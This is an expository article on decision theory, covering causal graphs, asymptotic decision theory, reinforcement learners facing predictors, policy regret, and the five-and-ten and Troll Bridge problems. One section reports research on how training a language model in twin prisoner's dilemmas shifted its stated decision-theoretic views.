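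An agent that is free to add new causal arrows might add one where there is only a correlation. Armstrong discusses XOR blackmail, in which a homeowner has heard a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and what she would do if she received a letter demanding $1,000. It sends the letter only if she has no termites and would pay, or has termites and wouldn't pay. Everyone who receives the letter and pays therefore has no termites. EDT recommends paying, although paying doesn't affect whether she has termites, and CDT recommends refusing.

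Armstrong expects an ACDT agent with enough experience to learn that an arrow from its decision to the letter makes its predictions more accurate, while an arrow to the termites doesn't. It would then refuse to pay. But the agent has to learn from the occasions when no letter came as well as those when one did. Among people who receive letters, paying always goes with a sound house, so an agent that learned only from them would wrongly draw an arrow from its decision to the termites. Across all occasions, termites are as common among people who would pay as among people who wouldn't.

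ACDT has a different problem when the agent makes no decision in the situation where the prediction matters. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The agent makes no choice after heads, so ACDT has no decision there to draw an arrow from, and the agent refuses to pay on tails. Armstrong suggests drawing the arrows from the agent's policy or its code instead of its decision.

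### Asymptotic decision theory

Asymptotic decision theory (ADT), proposed in 2016, was an earlier attempt to make an agent learn all the places where its policy appears. It uses functions called embedders, which take a policy and return the result of following it. For Newcomb's problem, one embedder might put the policy only where the agent chooses, and another might also put it where the predictor runs its model.

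An ADT agent has a list of possible embedders and learns which to use in three steps:

1. It puts its own program into each embedder and rejects any that don't reproduce the payoffs it actually receives.
2. It works out the best payoff that each remaining embedder promises for any policy on its list.
3. It chooses the embedder with the highest promise and follows the policy that achieves it.

According to *Where does ADT Go Wrong?*, the main success of this approach is Agent Simulates Predictor, a problem in which a fast agent can lose the million by working out the predictor's forecast. With the right embedder, an ADT agent sees that the opaque box is empty under a policy of always taking both boxes, so it takes only the opaque box.

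The trouble comes in the game of chicken, where two drivers race toward each other and each can swerve or go straight. Going straight is best if the other driver swerves, but if both go straight they crash. When an ADT agent plays against a copy of itself, three embedders are plausible:

| Embedder | Where the policy goes | What the other driver believes |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | Both drivers | Not needed, since both follow the policy |
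| Spoofer | First driver only | It is facing that policy |
| Delusion | First driver only | It is facing an ADT agent |

If the agent puts its own program into any of these, the result is two ADT agents playing each other, which is what really happens, so all three seem to pass the first step. The spoofer promises the best outcome, because the other driver would swerve if it knew it was facing someone who always goes straight. Both agents choose the spoofer, each acting as if it moved first and the other would adapt, so both go straight and crash.

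Later work disputed this argument. If the agents kept crashing, the spoofer would keep predicting a payoff that never came, and the agent would eventually reject it. The original argument conflated an opponent that considers only one embedder with one that considers all three.

Chicken turned out to be a counterexample anyway, as *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) explains. Suppose going straight pays 1 if the other driver swerves, swerving pays 0.8 and crashing pays 0. The agent can also use a device that swerves with probability 0.9. Under the copy embedder, both drivers use the device, and each expects

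0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81

Suppose the agent uses the copy embedder 90% of the time and the delusion embedder 10% of the time. Under the delusion embedder, the other driver swerves with probability 0.9 × 0.9, so going straight also appears to be worth 0.81, and the agent has no reason to prefer either embedder. But the two agents are identical and always use the same embedder in the same round, so they crash whenever they use the delusion embedder. Their true average is 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73, and they never learn to do better. If they used the delusion embedder less often, going straight would look more attractive, and they would return to using that embedder.

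The proposed repair adds another test, in which the agent compares the value an embedder assigns to a policy with the value the agent should expect given that it actually chooses that policy. The delusion embedder assigns 0.81 to going straight, but when the agent goes straight because of that embedder, its copy does too, and the agent gets 0. The agent therefore rejects the embedder. Armstrong's CDT agent would fail the same test, because its model assigns at least 1 to the next round, while a perfect predictor ensures that the agent gets −1 whichever word it says.

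With this extra test, *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* proves that the agent's average shortfall, compared with always using the true embedder, shrinks to zero. The proof assumes that the list of embedders is finite and includes the true one, and that the true one passes both tests. The list must be finite because the agent is optimistic. If the list contained, for every number n, an embedder in which pressing a button gives n electric shocks and then rewards forever, the agent would keep pressing, because after any number of shocks, the rewards would still be about to begin according to some embedder. A list that grows slowly might avoid this. The largest obstacle is guaranteeing that the true embedder passes the first test, because an agent that tightens the test too quickly may reject the true embedder.

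## What trial-and-error learners converge to

An agent can learn to face a predictor without causal graphs or embedders. The simplest learner tracks the average payoff it has received after each action and usually takes the action with the highest average. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, it needs only two averages, one for one-boxing and one for two-boxing. In a small fraction of rounds it tries another action, in case early bad luck made that action look worse than it is. This is a basic form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. An agent that meets several situations keeps a separate value for each action in each situation and counts later rewards as well as immediate ones.

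A trial-and-error learner has no hypotheses about the predictor. It doesn't estimate R1 or R2, and it couldn't distinguish a predictor from a slot machine with the same payoffs.

### Repeating what has paid

Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, considers an agent that faces a series of similar Newcomb problems and does whatever brought high rewards in earlier ones. Oesterheld shows that this rule, often called the law of effect, leads to the choices EDT recommends.

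Over many rounds, the average payoff after each action approaches the expected payoff conditional on that action. A learner that takes the action with the higher average therefore ends up choosing as EDT does. If the predictor is right 90% of the time about both actions, the averages approach $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing, so the learner takes one box.

The learner also does not have to decide which other people it resembles, because its record contains only its own choices. But it needs many rounds, and the predictor has to work the same way throughout.

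The rewards also have to reflect what was in the box. Oesterheld (2019) studies agents whose reward comes from an overseer who calculates the expected value of the agent's action, so the overseer's decision theory also affects the agent's behaviour. Suppose the overseer can't see inside the opaque box and scores each action with the CDT formula, using the same estimate of the contents for both. Two-boxing always scores $1,000 more, so a learner trained on these scores will take both boxes however accurate the predictor is.

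Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), point out that results like Oesterheld's also usually assume the learner assigns values to whatever it chooses. Many standard learners choose a policy, meaning a probability for each action, but assign values to the actions. This makes a large difference if the predictor knows only the policy, but none if it foresees the action.

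### Foreseeing the action or reading the policy

Suppose a perfect predictor foresees the agent's actual action, even when the agent chooses at random. One-boxing then always pays $1,000,000, and two-boxing always pays $1,000. After trying each action once, the learner prefers one-boxing and has no reason to change.

Now suppose the predictor knows only the agent's policy, as in Aaronson's variant, and fills the box with the same probability p that the agent will take one box. If its random draw is independent of the agent's, the averages are

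one-boxing: p × 1,000,000

two-boxing: p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

| What the predictor uses | Average after one-boxing | Average after two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| The actual action | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| The policy, p = 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| The policy, p = 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| The policy, p = 0.1 | $100,000 | $101,000 |

Two-boxing averages $1,000 more than one-boxing at every policy. A learner that keeps each policy long enough to measure both averages accurately, then shifts a little toward the better action, keeps lowering p, its probability of one-boxing, until it always takes both boxes. It then receives $1,000 a round, when always one-boxing would have paid $1,000,000. Each time the learner lowers p by 0.1, it loses $99,900 a round, but its comparison of the two actions shows only the $1,000 advantage of two-boxing.

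This is consistent with Oesterheld's result. An EDT agent that knew its own p would also take both boxes, because the policy screens off the action from the forecast, as Susan's craving screened off her smoking from the lesion. The learner doesn't know its policy, but all the data it gathers while p stays the same come from an agent with that policy.

A learner that kept an average payoff for each policy would do much better. If it used p = 0.9 for one month and p = 0.1 for the next, it would record about $900,100 a round for the first and $100,900 for the second, and further trials would lead it to p = 1. This works as long as the predictor responds to the policy the agent is currently using. If the predictor knew only how often the agent used each policy, the learner would have the same difficulty comparing policies as it had comparing actions.

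Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor foresees the action with some fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomize unpredictably. Ordinary reinforcement learning can handle those versions. They consider the policy-reading version more realistic for AI systems, which can make choices that look random even though their source code reveals the probabilities. That seems right if the predictor has the code but not the random numbers the program will use, since with both it could foresee the action.

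### Newcomblike decision processes

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, in which the reward and the next situation depend on the current situation and the agent's action. Bell and colleagues define a Newcomblike decision process, in which the reward and the next situation can also depend directly on the agent's policy. For example, other drivers may cut in front of a self-driving car more often if they know that its policy is cautious. Unlike most of game theory, the model doesn't assume that these drivers respond rationally.

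In one version of Newcomb's problem, one-boxing pays 10 if the predictor forecast it and 0 otherwise, while two-boxing pays 15 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and 5 otherwise. The predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability p, the agent's own probability of one-boxing. Two-boxing is therefore worth 5 more than one-boxing under any given policy, even though always one-boxing pays 10 and always two-boxing pays 5.

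Their main theorem concerns learners that assign values to actions. It makes two assumptions:

1. The probability that the learner takes an action with nearly the highest estimated value approaches 1.
2. If the learner's policy settles down, its estimates approach the true values of the actions under that policy.

If the policy then converges, it converges to a ratifiable one, at least in the situations the learner keeps meeting. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes with positive probability has the highest expected payoff, given that the agent follows that policy. The learner would not settle on a policy under which another action was better, because its estimates would eventually reflect this and it would move away from the policy.

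In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always two-box, so the learner can't settle on one-boxing. Jeffrey proposed ratifiability as a standard for rational choice, but here it describes which policies a learner can settle on, whether or not they are rational.

The second assumption holds for several common learning rules if the learner tries every action infinitely often, adjusts its estimates at suitable rates, and faces a continuous process, in which a small change in the policy changes outcomes only slightly. Bell and colleagues think continuity is often realistic. Even a predictor with the agent's source code may have to run it many times to estimate the probabilities, and those estimates would change smoothly with the policy. They also prove that every continuous process has at least one ratifiable policy, while a discontinuous one may have none.

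If the learner stops exploring, a weaker condition applies. The actions it still takes must be equally good under its policy, but an action it has abandoned could be better. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, including one that always one-boxes. A learner that stops exploring at the right moment could therefore keep getting the million, but it could just as well get stuck two-boxing.

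A ratifiable policy can be very bad. In one of their examples, the agent has two actions and takes the first with probability p. The first action gives a reward of 1 − 100(p − 0.5)², and the second gives 1 less. The best policy has p = 0.505 and an average reward of about 0.5. But the first action is better at every p, so a learner that converges must converge to p = 1, where its reward is −24.

A decision problem can also have several ratifiable policies. Suppose the agent plays a coordination game against an opponent who draws its action from the same policy. If both choose A they get 2 each, if both choose B they get 1 each, and otherwise they get nothing. When the agent chooses A with probability p, the expected payoff is 2p for A and 1 − p for B. B therefore looks better whenever p is below 1/3, and a learner that starts there may settle on B and receive half of what it could have received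 from A.

Bell and colleagues suggest that a learner could instead predict the payoff as a function of its whole policy. This avoids the problem in principle, though they say it is not yet clear how practical it is. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* describes an agent that plans for the worst case and compares whole policies. But the researchers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

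### Learners that never settle

A learner may not reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists. In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, Death draws his destination from the agent's policy, and the agent gets 10 for avoiding him and 0 for meeting him. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability 1/2. This is also the best policy, with an average payoff of 5.

A learner that takes its favourite action except for occasional experiments can't do this, because it never gives both cities equal probability. When it favours Damascus, Death is usually there, so Aleppo looks better and the learner switches, but then Death does too. A learner that experiments in 10% of rounds averages only 1.8, and this average falls toward 0 as the experiments become rarer.

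A softmax learner can mix its actions, giving higher probabilities to those with higher estimated values. The lower a setting called the temperature, the more strongly the learner favours the action with the highest estimate.

Bell and colleagues tested softmax on an asymmetric version of the problem, in which meeting Death in Aleppo pays 5 instead of 0. If the agent goes to Aleppo with probability y, the two cities are worth

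Damascus: 10y

Aleppo: 10 − 5y

These are equal when y is 2/3, which makes each city worth about 6.7. This policy is again both the best one and the only ratifiable one. The researchers lowered the temperature at different speeds and ran the learner at least 20,000 times at each speed. They counted a run as successful if the learner valued Aleppo at 5.5 or more after 5,000 rounds, since always going to Aleppo would pay only 5. When the temperature fell slowly enough, the learner reliably found the best mixture just by following the averages, with no model of Death reading its policy. It did not find the mixture reliably when the temperature fell quickly.

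Lowering a softmax learner's temperature slowly doesn't always make it converge. Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action game, the Repellor Problem, whose only ratifiable policy is to choose all three actions equally often. The actions form a cycle, and each gives a higher reward when the agent is more likely to take the next one. Near the equal mixture, a bonus also favours whichever action the agent already takes most, so a softmax learner that comes close to the mixture tends to move away again. Bell and colleagues prove that a broad class of learners, including softmax learners whose temperature falls to zero, will almost surely never settle on a policy in this game if they keep exploring.

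A more natural example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who samples moves from the agent's own policy, where a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss -10. If the agent mostly plays rock, paper looks best. Once it mostly plays paper, scissors looks best, and then rock again. In the simulations, a learner that usually took the action that looked best kept cycling, and the cycles grew longer. The researchers believe that neither this learner's policy nor the share of rounds in which it plays each action ever converges, but they haven't proved it.

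Failing to settle may even help the agent here. The only ratifiable policy is to play all three actions equally often, which loses an average of 3 per round and is the worst policy. Always playing rock would give a draw every round, and a learner that stays with one action for long periods comes closer to that result.

Bell and colleagues study learners that favour one action at a time and gradually stop experimenting. They prove that if the share of rounds given to each action settles, all the actions with a positive share must give the same reward when the agent always takes them. Both actions in the original Death in Damascus meet this condition, since always going to either city gives a reward of 0. In Newcomb's problem, always one-boxing and always two-boxing give different rewards, so if the shares settle, one of the two actions must have a share of zero.

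Trial-and-error learners don't have to converge to one-boxing. Suppose a learner faces the earlier payoffs of $1,000,000 and $1,000, experiments in 10% of rounds, and averages over its whole history. While it favours one box, the opaque box is full 90% of the time, so its averages approach $900,000 for one-boxing and $901,000 for two-boxing, and it eventually switches. The opaque box is then full only 10% of the time. The average for two-boxing drops, but the average for one-boxing hardly changes because the learner seldom takes one box, so it usually switches back within a round or two. Once in this pattern, the learner favours two boxes in only about one round in 7,000 and earns almost $900,000 a round.

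The theorem therefore implies only that a learner facing a policy-reading predictor ends up poor if it settles, and it may never settle. The learner in this example one-boxes because its average for one-boxing is out of date whenever it tries two-boxing, not because it has learned why the boxes were full.

### Early experiments with a fixed accuracy

Researchers had tried ordinary learning algorithms on a version of Newcomb's problem before this theory existed. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, imagined an underwater robot and a human diver in a small submarine, who can't communicate and must each decide whether to repair a leaking oil well. If the robot repairs the well, its penalty is 2,000 if the human also repairs it and 4,000 if not. If the robot does nothing, its penalty is 1,000 if the human repairs the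 well and 3,000 if not. The robot's penalty is therefore always 1,000 lower if it does nothing, so doing nothing corresponds to taking both boxes.

In the Newcomb version, the forecast matches the robot's choice with a fixed probability. Repairing and doing nothing have equal expected costs when that probability is 0.75, which is also the value of the general cutoff from the start, 1/2 + K/(2M), with K = 1,000 and M = 2,000. Two learners each ran for 10,000 rounds, 50 times. One kept simple averages and the other used a standard algorithm called SARSA. Both learned to repair when the probability of a match was high and to do nothing when it was low, as EDT recommends.

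Meyer and colleagues report that near 0.75 the SARSA learner couldn't learn what to do and chose at random. At exactly 0.75, both actions lose 2,500 on average, so neither is better. The more serious limitation is that their predictor doesn't model the robot. The researchers set its accuracy, which stays the same however the robot's policy changes. The experiment confirms Oesterheld's result for a predictor of actions, but it couldn't have revealed the problem that Bell and colleagues later found.

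### Environments that run a copy of the agent

A predictor can also forecast what a learner will do by running the learner. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues define an extended environment as one that can simulate the agent and base rewards on what the agent would do in other circumstances. An ordinary learning algorithm can run in such an environment unmodified.

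In their Tempting Button game, each turn has a 25% chance of presenting a button. If there is a button, the agent gets 1 for pushing it and −1 for leaving it alone. If there isn't, the environment runs a copy of the agent to find out whether it would have pushed a button in that position. The agent then gets −1 if it would have and 1 if it wouldn't. The averages per turn are

always push: 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (−1) = −0.5

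never push: 0.25 × (−1) + 0.75 × 1 = 0.5

Whenever a button is present, pushing it pays 2 more and has no later cost. So pushing is the only ratifiable policy, and never pushing is the best one. The researchers ran four standard algorithms for 100,000 turns each and repeated the test five times:

| Algorithm | Average reward per turn |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.449 |
| DQN | −0.467 |
| A2C | −0.498 |
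| PPO | −0.242 |

All four did worse than an agent that tossed a coin at every button, which would average 0. An agent that pushes a fraction x of buttons, real and simulated, averages 0.5 − x, so PPO's result corresponds to pushing about 74% of them. Bell and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover A2C and PPO, which adjust their policies directly, but they also did badly.

On turns when the room has no button, nothing the agent does changes its reward, so a learner that compares the results of its actions will find no difference and treat the losses as a feature of those rooms. It has correctly learned that pushing the button gives a reward of 1 and leaving it alone gives −1, but it has no record connecting its habit of pushing with its losses in rooms without buttons.

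An extended environment can also base rewards on what the agent would do in situations it could never reach. Alexander and colleagues prove that two agents can behave identically in every situation they can reach and still receive different rewards, because they behave differently in a situation that occurs only in the simulation. In one game, the agent gets 1 if it acts as it would have acted had all its past rewards been zero, and −1 otherwise.

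One proposed modification for games of this kind is the "reality check". The agent compares the actions in its apparent history with those it would have taken. If they differ, it concludes that the history isn't real and repeats its first action from then on. A mismatch never occurs in real play, but one soon occurs for the simulated copy whose rewards the environment has set to zero. The copy then always takes the same action, and the real agent can learn by trial and error which action that is.

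They combined this game, and another based on the agent's learning rate, with a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart. The reality check significantly improved the results of both DQN and PPO. It works by making the copy's behaviour simple, so the learner still doesn't need to represent that it is being simulated. The reality check wouldn't help with the Tempting Button, because the simulation there changes only what the agent currently sees, not its past actions.

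### A language model trained against itself

A language model differs from these learners because it can read that its opponent is a copy and reason about what follows. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a 2026 research note, reports the results of training Kimi K2.6 on such problems. Each prompt told the model that it was playing another instance of itself. Each player got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 and the other got −1.

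For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 answers and scored each by its average result against the other 15. They then made answers with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely. If 8 of the 16 cooperate, a cooperator scores

(7 × 1 + 8 × (−1)) / 15 = −0.07

and a defector scores

(8 × 2 + 7 × 0) / 15 = 1.07

Defectors score 17/15, or about 1.13, more than cooperators, however many cooperators there are, as long as there are some of each. This is the same situation as with the policy-reading predictor. The opponent's move is drawn independently from the same policy, so defecting always scores higher, even though a model that always cooperated would get 1 per game and one that always defects gets 0. After 70 training steps, the model had converged on defecting.

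The training also changed what the model said about decision theory in general. In 1,000 samples, it was 3.4 times as likely as before to call CDT the correct theory. On a benchmark of 130 questions about decision theory, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the model answered "yes" in 18 of 20 samples, up from none before training.

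In a sample from the first training step, the model reasoned that an identical copy reading the same prompt would reach the same conclusion, and it cooperated. So it could already represent the connection between its choice and its opponent's, which the simpler learners never do. The scoring method favoured answers that ignored this connection, whereas scoring the model's policy as a whole would have favoured cooperation.

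The researchers chose this setup to produce the effect with few resources, and they think developers are very unlikely to train commercial models on problems that resemble it so closely. They expect that the pressure toward CDT may be much weaker and noisier in more general multi-agent training, but they have no good estimate of its size.

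## Why exploring misleads an agent that is being predicted

An agent sees only the result of the choice it made. If it takes both boxes, it learns what was in them, but not what the predictor would have put there for an agent that was going to take only one. So it has to try the other option now and then. This works well with slot machines, whose payouts don't depend on the player's habits. It can fail badly when a predictor has filled the boxes based on what the agent usually does.

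### What a deviation shows

Suppose a predictor always forecasts the agent's usual choice, and the agent makes the other choice in a random 5% of rounds.

| Agent's habit | Payoff from the usual choice | Payoff from a deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Two-boxing | $1,000 | $0 |
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

An agent that usually takes both boxes finds an empty box whenever it takes only one, and learns that one-boxing costs $1,000. An agent that usually takes one box gains an extra $1,000 whenever it takes both, and learns the same thing. Both are right about the effect of an occasional deviation, but neither has learned that changing its habit would change its income by $999,000 a round.

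Collecting more data of this kind doesn't help. After 10,000 rounds, the habitual two-boxer has taken one box about 500 times and found it empty each time. In its record, R1 is 0 and R2 is 1, while in the habitual one-boxer's record, R1 is 1 and R2 is 0. Both pairs sum to 1, as they would if the predictor always made the same guess. So an agent that looks only at its own record can't distinguish a predictor that bases its predictions on the agent's habits from one that makes the same prediction for every agent.

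If the predictor could foresee the experiments, they would be informative, because the two-boxer would find a million dollars the first time it took one box.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a less artificial example. An agent that occasionally acts at random applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants somebody who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it. The agent may gain from stealing as a rare experiment, because the interviewer may not foresee it or may not think a single lapse worth punishing. But an agent that stole routinely would look untrustworthy to the interviewer.

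### Exploring whole policies

The agent can avoid this mistake by trying a new habit for long enough that the predictor responds to it. Suppose a predictor forecasts whichever choice the agent made more often in the last 20 rounds, and forecasts two-boxing if there is a tie. An agent that has always two-boxed switches to one-boxing. For the first 11 rounds the box is empty, and the agent loses $1,000 a round compared with its old habit. By the twelfth round, the agent has one-boxed in 11 of the last 20 rounds, so the predictor fills the box, and from then on the agent gains $999,000 a round. Its gain in the twelfth round alone is about 90 times the $11,000 it lost by switching.

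An agent that explores at random would almost never discover this. If it takes one box in 5% of rounds, the chance that it does so in at least 11 of any given 20 rounds is about 1 in 1.9 billion. Even then, it would probably take both boxes in the next round, as it nearly always does, and attribute the million to two-boxing.

Trying each habit for a while can also mislead if the agent switches too soon. Suppose it alternates between blocks of one-boxing and blocks of two-boxing, and averages its payoffs over each kind of block:

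| Rounds in each block | Average while one-boxing | Average while two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | $476,190 | $477,190 |
| 22 | $500,000 | $455,545 |
| 100 | $890,000 | $101,000 |

At the start of each block, the predictor is still responding to the agent's choices in the previous block. A two-boxing block therefore begins with ten boxes that are full because the agent was one-boxing before, and a one-boxing block begins with 11 empty ones. With blocks of 21 rounds, two-boxing still looks $1,000 better.

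*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) gives a general theory of this problem. Researchers usually judge a learner by its regret, which is how much better it would have done with the best single action. The standard definition assumes that the opponent would have reacted the same way if the learner had acted differently. By this measure, the habitual one-boxer has a regret of $1,000 a round and the habitual two-boxer has none. Arora and colleagues instead define policy regret, which takes into account how the opponent would have reacted to the other action. The one-boxer's policy regret is zero, and the two-boxer's is close to $999,000 a round.

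They also show how to adapt an ordinary learner. It chooses an action, repeats it for a block of b rounds, and treats the average result as a single observation. If the opponent remembers only the last m rounds and b is larger than m, the policy regret over T rounds, compared with always taking any one action, is at most

b × R(T/b) + T × m/b + b

Here R(T/b) is the largest standard regret the ordinary learner could have over T/b rounds, and losses range from 0 to 1. The middle term accounts for the first rounds of each block, up to m of them, when the opponent is still reacting to earlier actions. Longer blocks reduce that term but give the learner fewer observations. For a standard learner choosing among a few actions, the best block length grows roughly as the cube root of T, and policy regret per round shrinks toward zero as T grows.

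No method works against every opponent with unlimited memory. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent that punishes the learner forever for its first action. The equivalent predictor would always forecast whatever the agent did in the first round. An agent that began by taking both boxes would never see a full box, however it explored afterwards.

Their guarantee also compares the learner only with agents that always make the same choice. Against the 20-round predictor, the best policy is to one-box 11 times in every 20 rounds, in a repeating pattern. This keeps the box full every round, so the agent averages $1,000,450. An agent that tried only the two constant policies would miss the extra $450.

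### Reputation and single encounters

When the agent switches to one-boxing against the 20-round predictor, it gains through ordinary cause and effect, because each time it takes one box, it adds to the record that the predictor will consult later. A CDT agent that cared about later rounds would make the same switch. If that agent knew which round was the last, it could take both boxes in the final ten rounds and still get the million every time.

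In a single encounter, the agent has no later rounds to influence. Neal also requires that the agent have plenty of time to think after the predictor has set up the boxes, because anything it thought before then might have causally influenced the prediction. An agent that has learned from long experience that habitual one-boxing earns more may have learned only that reputations matter. That lesson wouldn't give a CDT agent a reason to take one box from a predictor it will never meet again.

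The same experience can still contain evidence about how the predictor works. If the agent switches to one-boxing and finds 11 empty boxes followed by full ones, the predictor is probably counting past choices. If the first box is full, the predictor either detected the change in some other way or was lucky. A full first box would therefore be much better evidence that a similar predictor could foresee the agent's choice in a single encounter.

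### Predictors that respond to probabilities

Exploring policies is harder when the predictor responds to the probability of a choice. In Aaronson's variant, for example, the probability that the box is full equals the probability that the agent will take one box. In her exchange with Demski about Agent Simulates Predictor, Kosoy remarked that an agent would find this behavior hard to discover by experience.

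For example, suppose the agent one-boxes with probability p = 0.9 and finds the box full 90% of the time. This fits a predictor that responds to p and one that fills 90% of boxes for everyone equally well. As long as p stays at 0.9, whether a box is full or empty has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two predictors, so the agent learns nothing about which one it faces. Occasionally deviating by two-boxing doesn't help, because p already accounts for those deviations.

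The agent has to change p itself. If it lowers p to 0.8 and the predictor responds, it will need about 100 rounds on average to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favor of the right hypothesis, at a cost of about $10 million in expected winnings. A larger change would cost less overall. At a p of 0.1, three empty boxes in a row would multiply the odds by 729, at an expected cost of about $800,000 a round.

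Kosoy compares the difficulty to counterfactual mugging, where the agent's payment depends on what it would have done if a coin had landed the other way. She thinks the predictor that responds to probabilities is somewhat easier to handle. An agent could represent it with a hypothesis that describes only part of the environment's behavior, though the hypothesis would be complex and hard to learn. The difficulty disappears if the agent never randomizes, because its probability of one-boxing is then always 0 or 1 and its action shows which.

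Standard regret gives especially bad advice here. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe a version in which one-boxing pays 1/4 + p/2 and two-boxing pays p/4 more than that. The agent's average reward is

1/4 + p/2 + p(1 − p)/4

which rises from 0.25 when p is 0 to 0.75 when p is 1. Its regret is p²/4, which also rises with p. An agent that minimized regret would therefore always take both boxes and get a third of the reward it could have had.

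### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that never explores can go wrong even without a predictor. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. In the informal version of the mistake given in *5 and 10*, the agent supposes that it will take the $5, remembers that it always takes the larger amount, and concludes that $5 must be more than $10.

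An EDT agent's formula also fails if the agent is certain that it will take the $5. The expected payoff of taking the $10 is then conditional on an event with probability 0, so calculating it means dividing zero by zero.

Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent can even prove a false lesson to itself. Their agent knows its own program and searches for proofs about what it would get from each bill. It takes the $5 if it proves that doing so would bring more than taking the $10, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". The argument uses Löb's theorem from logic, by which a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.

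1. Suppose there is a proof of P.
2. With enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5.
3. The agent gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
5. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent can prove this.
6. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove P, so it takes the $5.

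Neither more thought nor experience corrects the error, because the agent never takes the $10. An agent that doesn't use proofs can get stuck in the same way. Suppose its beliefs come from a betting market, and bets about what happens if it takes the $10 are void whenever it takes the $5. A wealthy bettor could keep the agent taking the $5 by betting that the $10 bill is worth nothing, and would never lose money because the bets would always be void.

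An agent can still choose badly when it is slightly unsure of its own choice. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be disastrous because it would be insane if it did, and that expectation may be the only reason it goes left.

They consider deliberate exploration a better remedy, but only if the agent can't tell when it is about to explore. If it could, it might treat those rounds as a special case and ignore what it learned from them. But a predictor that knows no more about the agent than the agent knows about itself will also fail to foresee the exploration, so the agent will learn only what happens when the predictor doesn't expect its choice.

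### Troll Bridge

In *Troll Bridge*, Demski describes an agent that refuses to do something harmless because of how it would react to a proof. The agent can cross a bridge, for a payoff of 10, or take a worse route, for a payoff of 0. If the agent crosses for a dumb reason, a troll will blow up the bridge and the agent will get −10. Demski credits all the results to Sam Eisenstat.

One version uses a "chicken rule", which makes the agent do anything it is certain it won't do. The rule is meant to prevent false proofs like the one in the five-and-ten problem. The agent crosses if it assigns probability 0 to crossing, and otherwise crosses only if crossing has the higher expected payoff. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

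Suppose the agent could prove "if I cross, I get −10" and crossed anyway. It believes whatever it can prove, so crossing would have looked worse than staying. It must therefore have crossed because of the chicken rule, and the troll would have blown up the bridge. So a proof of the statement would make it true, and by Löb's theorem the agent can prove it. The agent therefore never crosses, and never finds out that the bridge would hold if it crossed because crossing looked better than staying.

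The size of the penalty makes no difference. Even if the explosion reduced the agent's payoff by only a millionth of a unit, the agent would still refuse a gain of 10, because it is certain the explosion would happen.

Demski also considers a troll that blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses as a random experiment. The experiments do end badly, but the agent can't learn from them what happens when it crosses deliberately. A learner that reasons about logic might cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 each time, and then find the proof and stop. Demski omits the full proof for this case. An ordinary trial-and-error learner never looks for proofs. If it starts out expecting crossing to be good, it will cross. Otherwise, its experiments may convince it that the bridge is always dangerous.

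A commenter suggested that the agent's reasoning is sane, since crossing would show that something had gone wrong with the agent. Demski replied that a chess player should work out what a move would lead to without first assuming that only a madman would make it. Otherwise the player might reject the move because it looks insane, when it looks insane only because the player rejects it. He compared Troll Bridge to the smoking lesion problem, because the agent treats crossing as a symptom of a fault in itself.

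His reply shows what is wrong with the agent's reasoning but doesn't supply a better method. Without the chicken rule, the agent is vulnerable to the false proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which Demski considers much more common. The agent could trust proofs slightly less, but then improving its beliefs about logic could make its decisions worse.

### Hypotheses that promise rewards

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid asking what an untaken option would have paid. In their theory, the agent faces a series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also considers a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. They call the agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

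1. In the long run, its estimates are no higher on average than the rewards it receives.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its recommendation. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if its total shortfall in these tests, compared with what it promised, grows without limit.

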